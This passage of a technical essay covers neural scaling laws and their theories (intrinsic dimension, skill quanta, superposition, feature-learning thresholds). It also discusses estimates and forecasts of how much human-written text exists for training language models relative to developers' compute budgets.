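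These long runs are evidence for Miñoza and colleagues' claim about networks of fixed size, but we can infer less from them about the largest model a given corpus can support.

### The missing term that grows with the model

Classical theory would add the term N/(2D) to the law, which is the k/(2n) formula with N parameters and D tokens. For a trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, this term is 0.017 nats, not much less than the corrected data term of 0.025. It also grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If we add it to the corrected law with a corpus of 300 trillion tokens, the loss is lowest at about 4 trillion parameters and rises beyond that, whereas without it the loss always falls as the model grows.

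*Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a term can exist without appearing in a fitted law. It studies regression on infinitely many independent directions in the data, where the variance of the i-th direction is i to the power −a, with a greater than 1. The model's inputs are only k random combinations of these directions. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the model's k parameters slightly after each of n examples, using each example once.

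Training starts with all parameters at zero and moves fastest along the directions with the most variance. With a step size of γ, it has time to learn the i-th direction only if nγ times i⁻ᵃ is at least about 1, which is true up to about i = (nγ)^(1/a). Each direction that it learns also picks up noise, which adds about 1/n to the error. Directions that it has no time to learn stay near zero and pick up almost none. Up to logarithmic factors, the noise therefore costs

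$$\frac{\min\{k,\,(n\gamma)^{1/a}\}}{n}$$

For small models, the noise term is the classical k/n. Once k exceeds the number of directions that training can reach, further parameters do not increase it. With a = 2, a million examples and all constants set to 1, training reaches about 1,000 directions. A model with a million parameters has a noise term of 0.001, whereas the classical formula would give 1.

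The directions left unlearned for lack of data cost about (nγ) to the power −(a−1)/a. For a large model this falls at the same rate as the noise term and exceeds it by a factor of about 1/γ, so anyone fitting a curve would see both as one data term. Adding the approximation error, Lin and colleagues prove that the loss in excess of the irreducible part is of order

$$k^{-(a-1)}+n^{-(a-1)/a}$$

up to logarithms. This has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' law. In simulations with a = 2, curve fitting gave exponents of 1.07 and 0.49, close to the predicted 1 and 0.5.

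The theory explains the form of the scaling law better than the fitted exponents. It always predicts a smaller exponent for data than for model size. Matching the corrected α of 0.35 requires a = 1.35, which gives a data exponent of 0.26 instead of the measured 0.37. The theory also assumes fixed features, whereas language models learn their own. Lin and colleagues only conjecture that the same mechanism hides the term in language models, reasoning that a single pass leaves those models underfitted.

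If they are right, the term stays small only while training is short. Further passes over the same text give a large model time to learn more directions, along with their noise, which Lin and colleagues suggest is why the simple law fails for repeated data. Newer laws include a penalty for repetition that grows with model size. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) starts from one such law. The floors of 1.72 and 1.83 nats therefore hold only for a single pass. A developer with no new text would make several passes, which could remove some of the optimisation error in the data term but could also bring back the extra error from a larger model.

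## Whether width or intrinsic dimension limits language models in practice

If the intrinsic dimension of text limits language models, that dimension should predict how fast their loss falls as they grow. The prediction works well for artificial data but not for language, where estimates of the dimension range from about 6 to more than 90. The evidence that width matters is stronger, though the amount of data limits how much width a model can use.

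### Measuring dimension from nearest neighbours

Suppose that many points lie evenly on a d-dimensional surface. For each point, let r₁ be the distance to its nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to its second nearest. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere within the ball of radius r₂, and a ball whose radius is smaller by a factor μ has a volume smaller by a factor μᵈ. Therefore

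$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>\mu\right)=\mu^{-d}$$

The ratio of a point's distance from its second-nearest neighbour to its distance from its nearest tends to be closer to 1 when the data's intrinsic dimension, d, is higher. The median ratio is 2 on a curve (d = 1), 1.15 in five dimensions and 1.008 in ninety. The logarithm of the ratio averages 1/d, so one can estimate d by dividing the number of points by the sum of these logarithms.

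Sharma and Kaplan apply this kind of method to the activations of a trained network's last hidden layer, which are the numbers the layer computes for each input. They use activations rather than the raw data because only the features needed for the task should count. In their checks, the method was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimated the dimension beyond that. One difficulty is that even the nearest neighbours are far away when there are many dimensions. Dividing a unit cube equally among 10,000 points gives each a cubic cell with sides of 0.16 in five dimensions and 0.90 in ninety.

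### Tests where the dimension is known

Sharma and Kaplan's theory predicts that the exponent α for model size is at least 4/d, and equals 4/d for a typical function. In their teacher-student experiments, 4/α closely matched the dimension measured from the students' activations. They also tried losses that raise the distance between the network's output and the target to a power p other than the 2 used in squared error. The exponent followed 2p/d, as the theory predicts.

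Another experiment added a function of three inputs to a separate function of six. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two functions' dimensions, but the six-input function alone determined the exponent. Even a correct measurement of d can therefore make scaling look harder than it is.

The evidence is more mixed for image classifiers. The relation held well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but the power laws were less clear on three other datasets. Even the smallest networks had a gap between training and test loss, so the experiments did not isolate the effect of model size.

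Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) tested the theory in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, using a particle physics problem whose dimension can be derived. Their networks learn to predict a quantity that determines how likely a collision is to produce certain particles with certain momenta. Each outgoing particle has three momentum components, and conservation of energy and momentum removes four degrees of freedom, so a collision with n_f outgoing particles has d = 3n_f − 4. The table compares the theoretical lower limit with the exponents they fitted for the amount of training data, using networks of a million parameters.

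| Outgoing particles | d | 4/d | Fitted data exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.72 to 2.24 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.23 to 1.93 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The exponents fall as the dimension rises, and they all exceed 4/d for processes with three or more particles. One of the two-particle processes has an exponent below the 4/d limit, perhaps because its target function has sharp peaks that a network fits poorly.

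But the limit is loose. Inferring the dimension of the five-particle process from its exponent, as 4/α, gives about 5 instead of 11. For a four-particle process, Bahl and colleagues used two low-compute training runs to predict correctly that reaching an error of 0.001 would take 17,000 examples. Using 4/d instead of the measured exponent would have given 560,000.

The networks' last hidden layers recovered the true dimension fairly accurately, but performance was still limited mainly by the amount of data. Even with training sets of up to a million examples, enlarging a network beyond about 10,000 parameters gained little or nothing. This fits the earlier calculation that a model of a given size is more likely to be short of data when the dimension is low.

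### Language has no single measured dimension

For language, Sharma and Kaplan examined the smallest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They took one activation vector from each of 10,000 texts and estimated a dimension of at least 90. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of α = 0.076, 4/α is only about 53. Sharma and Kaplan list possible reasons for the gap, including special structure in text and the way transformers mix information between layers.

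When they took the activations from 1,024 positions in a single passage instead, the dimension was only about 7. They concluded that one number may not describe the data well. The activations from a passage on one subject apparently occupy a small part of a much larger space.

The figure of 53 is doubtful, because the theory describes the loss above E, while the exponent of 0.076 describes the total loss. With the exponent of about 0.35 from the corrected Hoffmann fit, 4/α is 11.5, about an eighth of the measured dimension. Either text has a lot of structure that makes it easier to learn than a typical function of 90 variables, or the dimension of the activations is not the one that matters for the loss.

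The dimension may also depend on context length. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, assume that it rises with context length because a longer context carries more information. A longer context would then lower the best achievable loss but make that loss harder to approach with limited data. They trained small GPT-2-style models on 200 to 750 million tokens of web text. For each amount of text, the loss on fresh text rose beyond a best context length, which increased with the amount of text. They measured the information in the activations but not how the dimension changed, so the experiment supports the trade-off more than the proposed cause. If they are right about the cause, a developer partly chooses d by choosing the context length.

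### Reading the dimension off the exponent

Miñoza and colleagues instead infer the dimension d from published exponents α. Their theory fits a constant in each cell, rather than a linear function as Sharma and Kaplan's does, so it guarantees an exponent of only 2/d. From this they estimate that d = 2/α. The last column shows the dimension that the same exponents would imply under Sharma and Kaplan's assumption of a linear fit.

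| Data | α | 2/α | 4/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 26.3 | 52.6 |
| Language, Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.35 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| Video | 0.24 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Mathematics | 0.38 | 5.3 | 10.5 |

Miñoza and colleagues describe the values as order-of-magnitude estimates, because a fitted exponent also reflects optimisation and how well the data cover the problem. Their theorem gives only a lower bound, d ≥ 2/α, and the true dimension can be much larger. One of the three-particle processes that Bahl and colleagues studied has a true dimension of 5, but its fitted exponent for model size reached 1.85, which would make 2/α about 1.

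They attribute the gap between 26.3 and 5.7 to under-training in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. A simpler explanation is that only the second exponent describes the loss with E subtracted. At around 400 million parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues' curve gives a dimension of about 26 before subtracting E and about 6 after. Since the theory describes the excess loss, 26.3 is not a valid estimate of the dimension of language, even if the theory is right.

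An appendix to the paper nevertheless treats the gap as a difference between kinds of data. It assigns 26.3 to raw internet text and values of 5.3 to 5.7 to curated collections, and calculates that halving the error on raw text takes about two million times as many neurons as halving it on mathematics. But both language exponents come from broad collections of text. If we use the Hoffmann-based value for language instead, the factor falls from about two million to 1.3.

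Predictions about the loss that use d = 2/α are also circular, because they only restate the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan say their own theory would be tautological for real data without an independent measurement of d. For language, the independent measurements range from 7 to over 90.

### Exponents that do not come from dimension

Power laws can arise even if the data don't lie on a surface of any particular dimension. In the regression theory of Lin and colleagues, the exponents depend only on the data's spectrum, meaning how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. The exponents of kernel methods, which predict by measuring how similar each new input is to the training inputs, also depend on such a spectrum. A low dimension can make a spectrum fall steeply, but so can other things. Bahl and colleagues object that most theories of this kind hold the network's features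 fixed and so miss much of what happens in ordinary training.

Michaud and colleagues proposed a different mechanism in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that a network learns discrete skills, or quanta, in order of how often they are useful. Let the k-th skill be needed with a frequency proportional to k to the power −a. A network with room for K skills then suffers a loss from the missing ones of

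$$\sum_{k>K}k^{-a}\propto K^{-(a-1)}$$

If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is a − 1. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, a corpus of D tokens is enough to learn roughly D^(1/a) skills, and the exponent for data is (a − 1)/a.

These two formulas are the same as in the regression theory, so loss curves alone cannot distinguish the two theories. Both predict a lower data exponent for language than the corrected Hoffmann fit gives. The manifold theory predicts equal exponents, which is closer to that fit, but this is weak evidence for it because the fitted data exponent varies widely with model size.

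The statistics of language offer another route. Shi and colleagues found that the loss of well-trained models falls with context length l roughly as a constant plus C/l^γ. Suppose that the correlation between two tokens falls with their distance as l to the power −c. In a corpus of D tokens, random fluctuations in measured correlations are of order D to the power −1/2, so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about D to the power 1/(2c). If it uses all the context up to that distance and nothing beyond it, its remaining loss is

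$$L-E\propto D^{-\gamma/(2c)}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues derived a relation of this form in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* (2026). γ and c can be measured from text and trained models without estimating a dimension. But the argument covers only the data exponent and does not predict how loss changes with width.

These explanations have different implications for a fixed corpus. If the loss depends on rare skills or faint long-range correlations, some of that loss will remain because the corpus contains too few examples of them. A larger model might learn more from those examples, but it can't learn a pattern that is indistinguishable from chance in the corpus.

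### Features that share too few directions

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) makes the best case for width as a limit. A layer with w neurons has w independent directions for representing features, and a language model has to represent many more features than that, including the tokens in its vocabulary. The model can give each of the most common features its own direction and ignore the rest. The loss then depends on how common the ignored features are, much as in the theory of skills.

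It can also represent all the features at once by letting them share directions, which is called superposition. Features that share directions interfere with one another. For K vectors of length one in w dimensions, the average squared overlap between two different vectors is at least

$$\frac{K-w}{w(K-1)}$$

and this is close to 1/w when K is much larger than w. With 50,000 features and 4,096 neurons the minimum is 0.00022. At 8,192 neurons it is 0.00010, slightly less than half. If the loss is proportional to the squared interference, it too falls as about 1/w, however common or rare the individual features are. Liu, Liu and Gore found that open language models use superposition heavily and that their loss does fall at close to this rate.

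The 1/w rate also agrees with the fitted scaling laws. A transformer's parameter count, N, is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width, w. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as w³, so 1/w is proportional to 1/N^(1/3). Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.34.

Interference would remain with unlimited data, so it is a form of approximation error. It supports Miñoza and colleagues' emphasis on width. Doubling the width halves this error, whereas their rate for squared error implies a reduction of only 5% at d = 26.3 and 22% at d = 5.7. However, doubling both width and depth takes eight times as many parameters. Under the corrected Hoffmann fit, doing so for a model with a trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.016 nats and leave the data term at 0.025 nats.

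### The width that a dataset can support

The superposition argument assumes that a network can learn where to put its features, but it may not be able to with limited data. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) calculate how many features a dataset of a given size can reveal.

In their model, a teacher network with one hidden layer of k neurons labels random inputs with d independent coordinates, and noise disturbs the labels. Each teacher neuron is a feature, and the i-th contributes to the output with a strength v_i proportional to i to the power −b, where b is greater than ½. A learner can recover a feature only if

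$$\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\text{noise variance}+\text{current error}}$$

exceeds a certain threshold. Below the threshold the data contain too little information about the feature for any method to recover it. As n grows, the features cross the threshold one after another, strongest first. The number that have crossed is the effective width,

$$k_c\propto\left(\frac{n}{d}\right)^{1/(2b)}$$

until all k features are recoverable. Each recovered feature leaves an error of order d/n, because the learner knows its direction only approximately. Each unrecovered one leaves an error of order v_i². The best possible error is thus of order

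$$\frac{k_c\,d}{n}+\sum_{i>k_c}v_i^2$$

With b = 1, quadrupling the data doubles the effective width and halves the error. Once all the features are recoverable, more data only refines them, and the error falls as 1/n.

Nguyen and Barbier also trained ordinary student networks of various widths on data from a teacher with 100 neurons and 200 inputs. Up to a critical width, the error fell as the students got wider, at about the predicted rate of 1/width for b = 1. Above that width, the error rose. With 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher did better than one as wide as the teacher, because the wider student also fitted directions that it could not learn from the data. These students made 10,000 passes over their data, so the experiment is closer to training on a fixed corpus than to a single pass over fresh text.

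The harm came from training a single wide network to fit its sample closely, not from the extra width itself. The theoretically best learner has the teacher's full width but avoids this penalty because it averages over all the networks compatible with the data.

The theory has the same mathematical form as the theory of skills, with 2b in place of a. If it carried over to language with a model-size exponent of 0.35, the effective width would grow as the amount of data to the power 0.74, so doubling the corpus would let a developer use about 67% more width. This extrapolation is speculative because the theory assumes Gaussian inputs and features that do not interact, and its derivation is heuristic. Nguyen and Barbier's simulations of the best learner started from the teacher's own recoverable features, so they confirm the predicted errors but not the effective width. In a version with two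 hidden layers, the error fell as 1/n regardless of the strengths of the features, so the slow power law may occur only in the simpler network.

Even so, the result describes how width and data together limit a model. Width is the limit when a network is narrower than the effective width, which the data determine. A developer with a fixed corpus can benefit from widening a network until it can represent everything that can be learned from the corpus. The remaining error then comes from features that can be learned only poorly from the corpus, or not at all.

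### Changing the exponent or only the constant

A better architecture can lower the loss by the same factor at every model size, or it can make the loss fall faster as the model grows, which helps more at larger sizes. Sharma and Kaplan expected architecture to affect the exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls, mainly through the dimension of what the network learns. They pointed to Kaplan and colleagues' finding that transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, improved at similar rates and differed mainly by a constant factor.

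*Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (Queiruga, 2026) gives an example where the exponent does change. Many current language models use gated linear units, in which each neuron multiplies two linear functions of its input and switches off when one of them is negative. The product is quadratic, so the network can fit a parabola in each cell, whereas a plain ReLU network fits a straight line. In one dimension, with cells of width h, the remaining error is of order h³ instead of h². The table gives the exponents with which the root-mean-square error fell as the networks grew.

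| Problem | Inputs | Plain network | Gated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 1 | 2.13 | 3.08 |
| Product of two sine waves | 2 | 0.91 | 1.55 |
| Friedman 1, a synthetic benchmark | 5 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Airfoil measurements | 5 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| California house prices | 8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

For squared error, the change would raise Sharma and Kaplan's exponent from 4/d to 6/d. At d = 26, halving the loss would then take about 20 times as many parameters instead of 91 times. But the advantage requires a smooth target, and it disappeared on the house-price data. Queiruga tested only small, shallow networks and doubts that the effect dominates in large models, because the functions those models compute may not be smooth enough.

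Building known symmetries into a network had a less clear effect. On the five-particle process, Bahl and colleagues compared their plain network with a transformer that respects the symmetries of the physics. The transformer had a much lower error at every dataset size. Its fitted data exponent was higher, 0.91 compared with 0.77, although Bahl and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. On another process, the transformer had no clear advantage and was harder to train.

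Lowering the constant in the data term helps a developer with a fixed corpus, even if the exponent stays the same. In the corrected Hoffmann fit, a 10% reduction in that term is equivalent to having a third more text. A steeper exponent for model size helps by reducing approximation error faster as the model grows, so estimation error becomes the main limit at a smaller size and further widening helps less.

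Curation could change the exponent too, but there is little evidence for this from language. Miñoza and colleagues report an exponent of 0.38 for mathematics, close to the 0.35 for general text. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* treats the ratio between the exponents for model size and data as a sign of corpus quality. For its chemistry models, the exponent for model size is nearly twice the one for data. The best amount of data therefore grows almost as the square of the number of parameters, so a developer who enlarges the model soon needs far more molecules.

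The most striking claim for curation comes from *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022), which shows in a simple theoretical model that error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, provided the examples are ranked well and a growing share is discarded. The paper also reports faster improvement than a power law on image datasets. However, this rate counts only the examples kept, and keeping the best tenth of a dataset requires a dataset ten times as large to choose from. Pruning therefore saves computing time more than it saves data. In the model, it is also best to keep the hardest examples when data are plentiful but the easiest when data are scarce, so a selection rule that works on a large corpus may be wrong for a small one.

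## How much human text exists and how much is used

The examples above used a final corpus of 300 trillion tokens, which is the best-known estimate of how much public text is worth training on. Large corpora that developers disclosed in 2025 contained up to about 40 trillion tokens. Most training runs whose size is roughly known are therefore limited by computing power rather than by text. But the margin is smaller than it looks, because the 300 trillion includes the same text several times.

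### Counting the public web

The estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They first published *Will we run out of data* in 2022 and rewrote it in 2024. The new version starts from the number of pages in Google's index, which they put at 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these central values gives

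$$250\times10^{9}\times\frac{7{,}000}{4}\approx 4.4\times10^{14}$$

or 440 trillion tokens. When they repeated the calculation with values drawn at random from each uncertainty range, the median was 510 trillion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages.

The size of the indexed web can be checked against an estimate of how much text people write. Based on user statistics from large platforms, people uploaded an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Assuming constant output per user, the total over the years is about 3,100 trillion. This includes text that search engines cannot reach, so it is an upper limit for the indexed web.

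| Source | Median, trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, as equivalent text tokens | 300 | not given |
| Video, as equivalent text tokens | 1,350 | not given |

Much of this text does little to improve a model. In one filtering experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, the best model was trained on a tenth of the original web data, and adding back the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. Other filters keep more, and Villalobos and colleagues conclude that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to use.

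They then allow for repetition, since a developer can train on the same text more than once. They count *effective* tokens, meaning the amount of fresh text that would produce an equally good model in a single pass, and assume that repetition multiplies the stock by three to five. A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion unique tokens, and tripling that gives about 300 trillion effective ones. In a summary of the new version, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

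In the notation used here, U is about 100 trillion tokens, and the equivalent D for a one-pass scaling law is 300 trillion. The 300 trillion already includes repeated epochs, so multiplying it by a number of epochs would count the repetition twice.

### Why the estimate rose after 2022

The 2022 version put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use all of it by 2024. It assumed that high-quality text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Curated text is scarce, so this assumption kept the estimate low.

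Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can be better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Experiments with repeated text raised it another two to five times, according to the summary. Together these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion to between 100 and 250 trillion, which explains most of the increase.

The thirtyfold revision therefore comes almost entirely from researchers changing what text they consider usable, rather than from new writing. Further findings about filtering or repetition could raise or lower the estimate.

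### The forecast of full use

By full use, Villalobos and colleagues mean that a single training run takes in as many effective tokens as exist. They project the size of the largest datasets in two ways and give each equal weight. One extends the historical trend, in which datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, from a starting point of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from a forecast of training computation, C. Combining C = 6ND with 20 tokens per parameter gives

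$$D=\sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

so the dataset grows only as the square root of computation.

The median estimate for when a training run will use all human text is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly a thousand times the estimate for GPT-4.

Many developers train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. At 100 tokens per parameter, they would use all the available human text by 2027, and at 2,000 they would already have done so in 2025. Llama 3 8B was trained on close to 2,000 tokens per parameter, but developers rarely train their largest models this way because of the cost.

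Uncertainty about the size of the stock affects these dates less than uncertainty about demand does. If demand grows 2.4 times a year, a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens, the top of the range, would run out only 2.6 years later than one of 100 trillion, the bottom.

### Corpora in 2025 and 2026

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At the historical growth rate, that would rise to 36 trillion in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026. The 2025 prediction was accurate for some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, including images. But Moonshot's Kimi K2, which is much larger than either at a trillion parameters, was trained on only 15.5 trillion tokens.

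36 trillion tokens is only 12% of the 300 trillion effective tokens, but it is a lot compared with Common Crawl, which contains between 13 and 52 trillion good tokens if 10% to 40% of it is usable. A developer who relies on this free archive may already be near the end of it, and would have to crawl the rest of the indexed web itself to get more. The disclosed counts also include some text written by models, so they overstate how much human text each run used.

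The leading closed developers reveal much less. OpenAI did not report the size of GPT-4's dataset, nor did Google for Gemini Ultra. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the large laboratories usually keep their training computation secret too, for competitive reasons. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made a partial exception in November 2026 with *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which plots the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 against release date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart but wanted to see the same losses plotted against training computation.

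### What a budget of 10²⁶ operations implies

Anthropic went further two weeks later. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 work on scaling laws, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress.

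That limit on operations also limits the number of tokens. If C is 10²⁶ in the formula C = 6ND, the product of parameters (N) and tokens (D) is about 1.7 × 10²⁵. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, this allows a model with 910 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.

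The best ratio may be higher for such models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Opus models have about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on about 60 tokens for each. That would be 27 trillion tokens and 7 × 10²⁵ operations, within the limit. He also guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose training the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

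| Training run | Operations | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 60 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 71 trillion | 122 trillion |
| Full use in the Epoch AI forecast | 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 trillion | 707 trillion |

A typical 2026 Claude model has therefore probably processed at most about a third as many tokens as the 100 trillion unique tokens available. The share of human text it has used is likely to be lower, because the operations include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, and the tokens include any repeated or machine-written text. A model could process 300 trillion tokens with the same number of operations only if it had no more than 56 billion parameters.

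The forecast assumed that training runs would be much larger by now. A steady path from GPT-4's estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 to 5 × 10²⁸ in 2028 would pass through about 3 × 10²⁷ in 2026, thirty times the limit for most Claude models. If other leading developers are like Anthropic, full use will come later than the median forecast. But they may differ, since Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Kaplan's statement also doesn't cover every Claude model, and Nesov thinks that the largest ones probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If his guess about the next one is also right, that model could process more tokens than there are unique usable tokens on the indexed web.

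Algorithmic progress could delay or hasten a shortage. A method that learns more from each token reduces the demand for text. One that only reduces the computation needed per token increases demand, because a developer can train on more tokens with the same computing budget. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but they don't know how much of this came from using data better.

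### Supply grows slowly and demand fast

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the amount of text on the indexed web grows by between 0% and 10% a year. Direct measurement suggests that Google's index hardly grew over a decade, possibly because old pages disappear about as fast as people create new ones. Estimates of the rate of disappearance range from 2% to 16% a year.

Computing power grows much faster. The last column of the table shows how fast the number of training tokens would grow if training runs grew at the given rate and tokens per parameter stayed constant.

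| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Implied growth factor for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 1.0 to 1.1 | not applicable |
| Largest training datasets, 2010 to 2024 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's spending on computation | 3 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's spending on computation | 4 | 2.0 |

The figure for chips comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the figures for spending come from Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Computation grows faster than spending if chips with the same performance become cheaper.

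If the largest training run uses 32 trillion tokens at the end of 2026 and that number grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, it would reach 300 trillion in late 2031. With a growth factor of 2.4, it would reach 300 trillion in mid-2029. Both dates assume that the largest run keeps its share of a developer's computing power. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. In that case, demand for text would stop growing well short of the stock.

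### What makes the usable stock smaller

Site owners can refuse to let developers use their text, and Stan reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) that publishers are adding bans on AI training. If such bans removed a quarter of all usable text and the amount used for training grew 2.4 times a year, developers would run out of text only four months earlier. The loss could still matter a great deal for particular subjects, since a ban by scientific publishers would remove text that forum posts cannot replace.

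New pages are also less likely to have been written by people. According to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Even if the web had grown by 10% a year since then and no old pages had disappeared, pages with these signs would make up only about a ninth of it. Their effect on growth is larger, because human text would account for at most about 7 percentage points of the 10% added each year. Whether machine-written text is useful for training is a separate question.

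Some of the best sources are also producing less new text. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site whose archive has been used to teach many models to code. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, the number had fallen below 50,000, according to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). The site's most skilled and reputable contributors were more likely to leave than others. The old answers remain, but they go out of date, and a larger model can't supply facts about software if nobody has written them down.

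The shortage is worse in some languages. Stan gives Chinese 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English. If the same shares applied to tokens, the indexed web would hold about 250 trillion tokens of English but fewer than 7 trillion of Chinese. If 10% to 40% of the Chinese tokens were usable, that would leave about 0.7 to 2.7 trillion, far less than current models process. Large platforms such as WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside developers, so the open web probably contains an unusually small share of what people write in Chinese. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build training datasets for fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and finance by 2028.

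A shortage of Chinese text presumably affects a Chinese model's knowledge of Chinese usage and local facts much more than its knowledge of mathematics and code, which it can still learn from text in other languages. A model can therefore have plenty of text overall but too little in one language, and the total stock doesn't measure that shortage.

### What makes it larger

AI companies have started to buy old books in bulk to scan them. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports single orders of 1,000 to a million books. At 100,000 words each, a million different books would contain about 0.13 trillion tokens, so reaching 13 trillion would take 100 million books. Books therefore add little to the total amount of text, though they may be valuable for their quality.

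Private text is far more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging applications each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could do so, because it would violate users' privacy, the average quality is probably low, and competing companies control different parts of it.

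Villalobos and colleagues count one image or one second of video as about 30 text tokens, and conclude that neither stock is large enough to prevent a shortage. Scientific and financial records are much larger, but it is unclear how much a language model would learn from them.

Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying writers makes sense for specialised material that a model lacks, but not for general text.

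### Whether data are the binding limit

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that data for pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) are finite and will run out at some point. Stan reports that Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, has warned of a "data wall" by the end of the decade.

Others point out that pretraining is still improving. Raschka argues that it never plateaued and merely attracted less attention than reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss figures support this. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.02 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.16 a year after that. Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in 2026.

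These views are compatible, because one concerns the end of the decade and the other the present. A falling loss is also weak evidence that text is abundant. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, so a larger share of code in training could have lowered it without any improvement on other text. A developer who is short of text also has reason to look for methods that learn more from each token, which would lower the loss too. The figures do show that a lack of new text has not yet stopped progress in pretraining.

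Villalobos and colleagues do not expect progress to stop when the text runs out, because they think investment in synthetic data, other media and data efficiency will probably succeed. In the meantime, a developer could enlarge the model while keeping the corpus fixed. They expect this to bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computation before levelling off.

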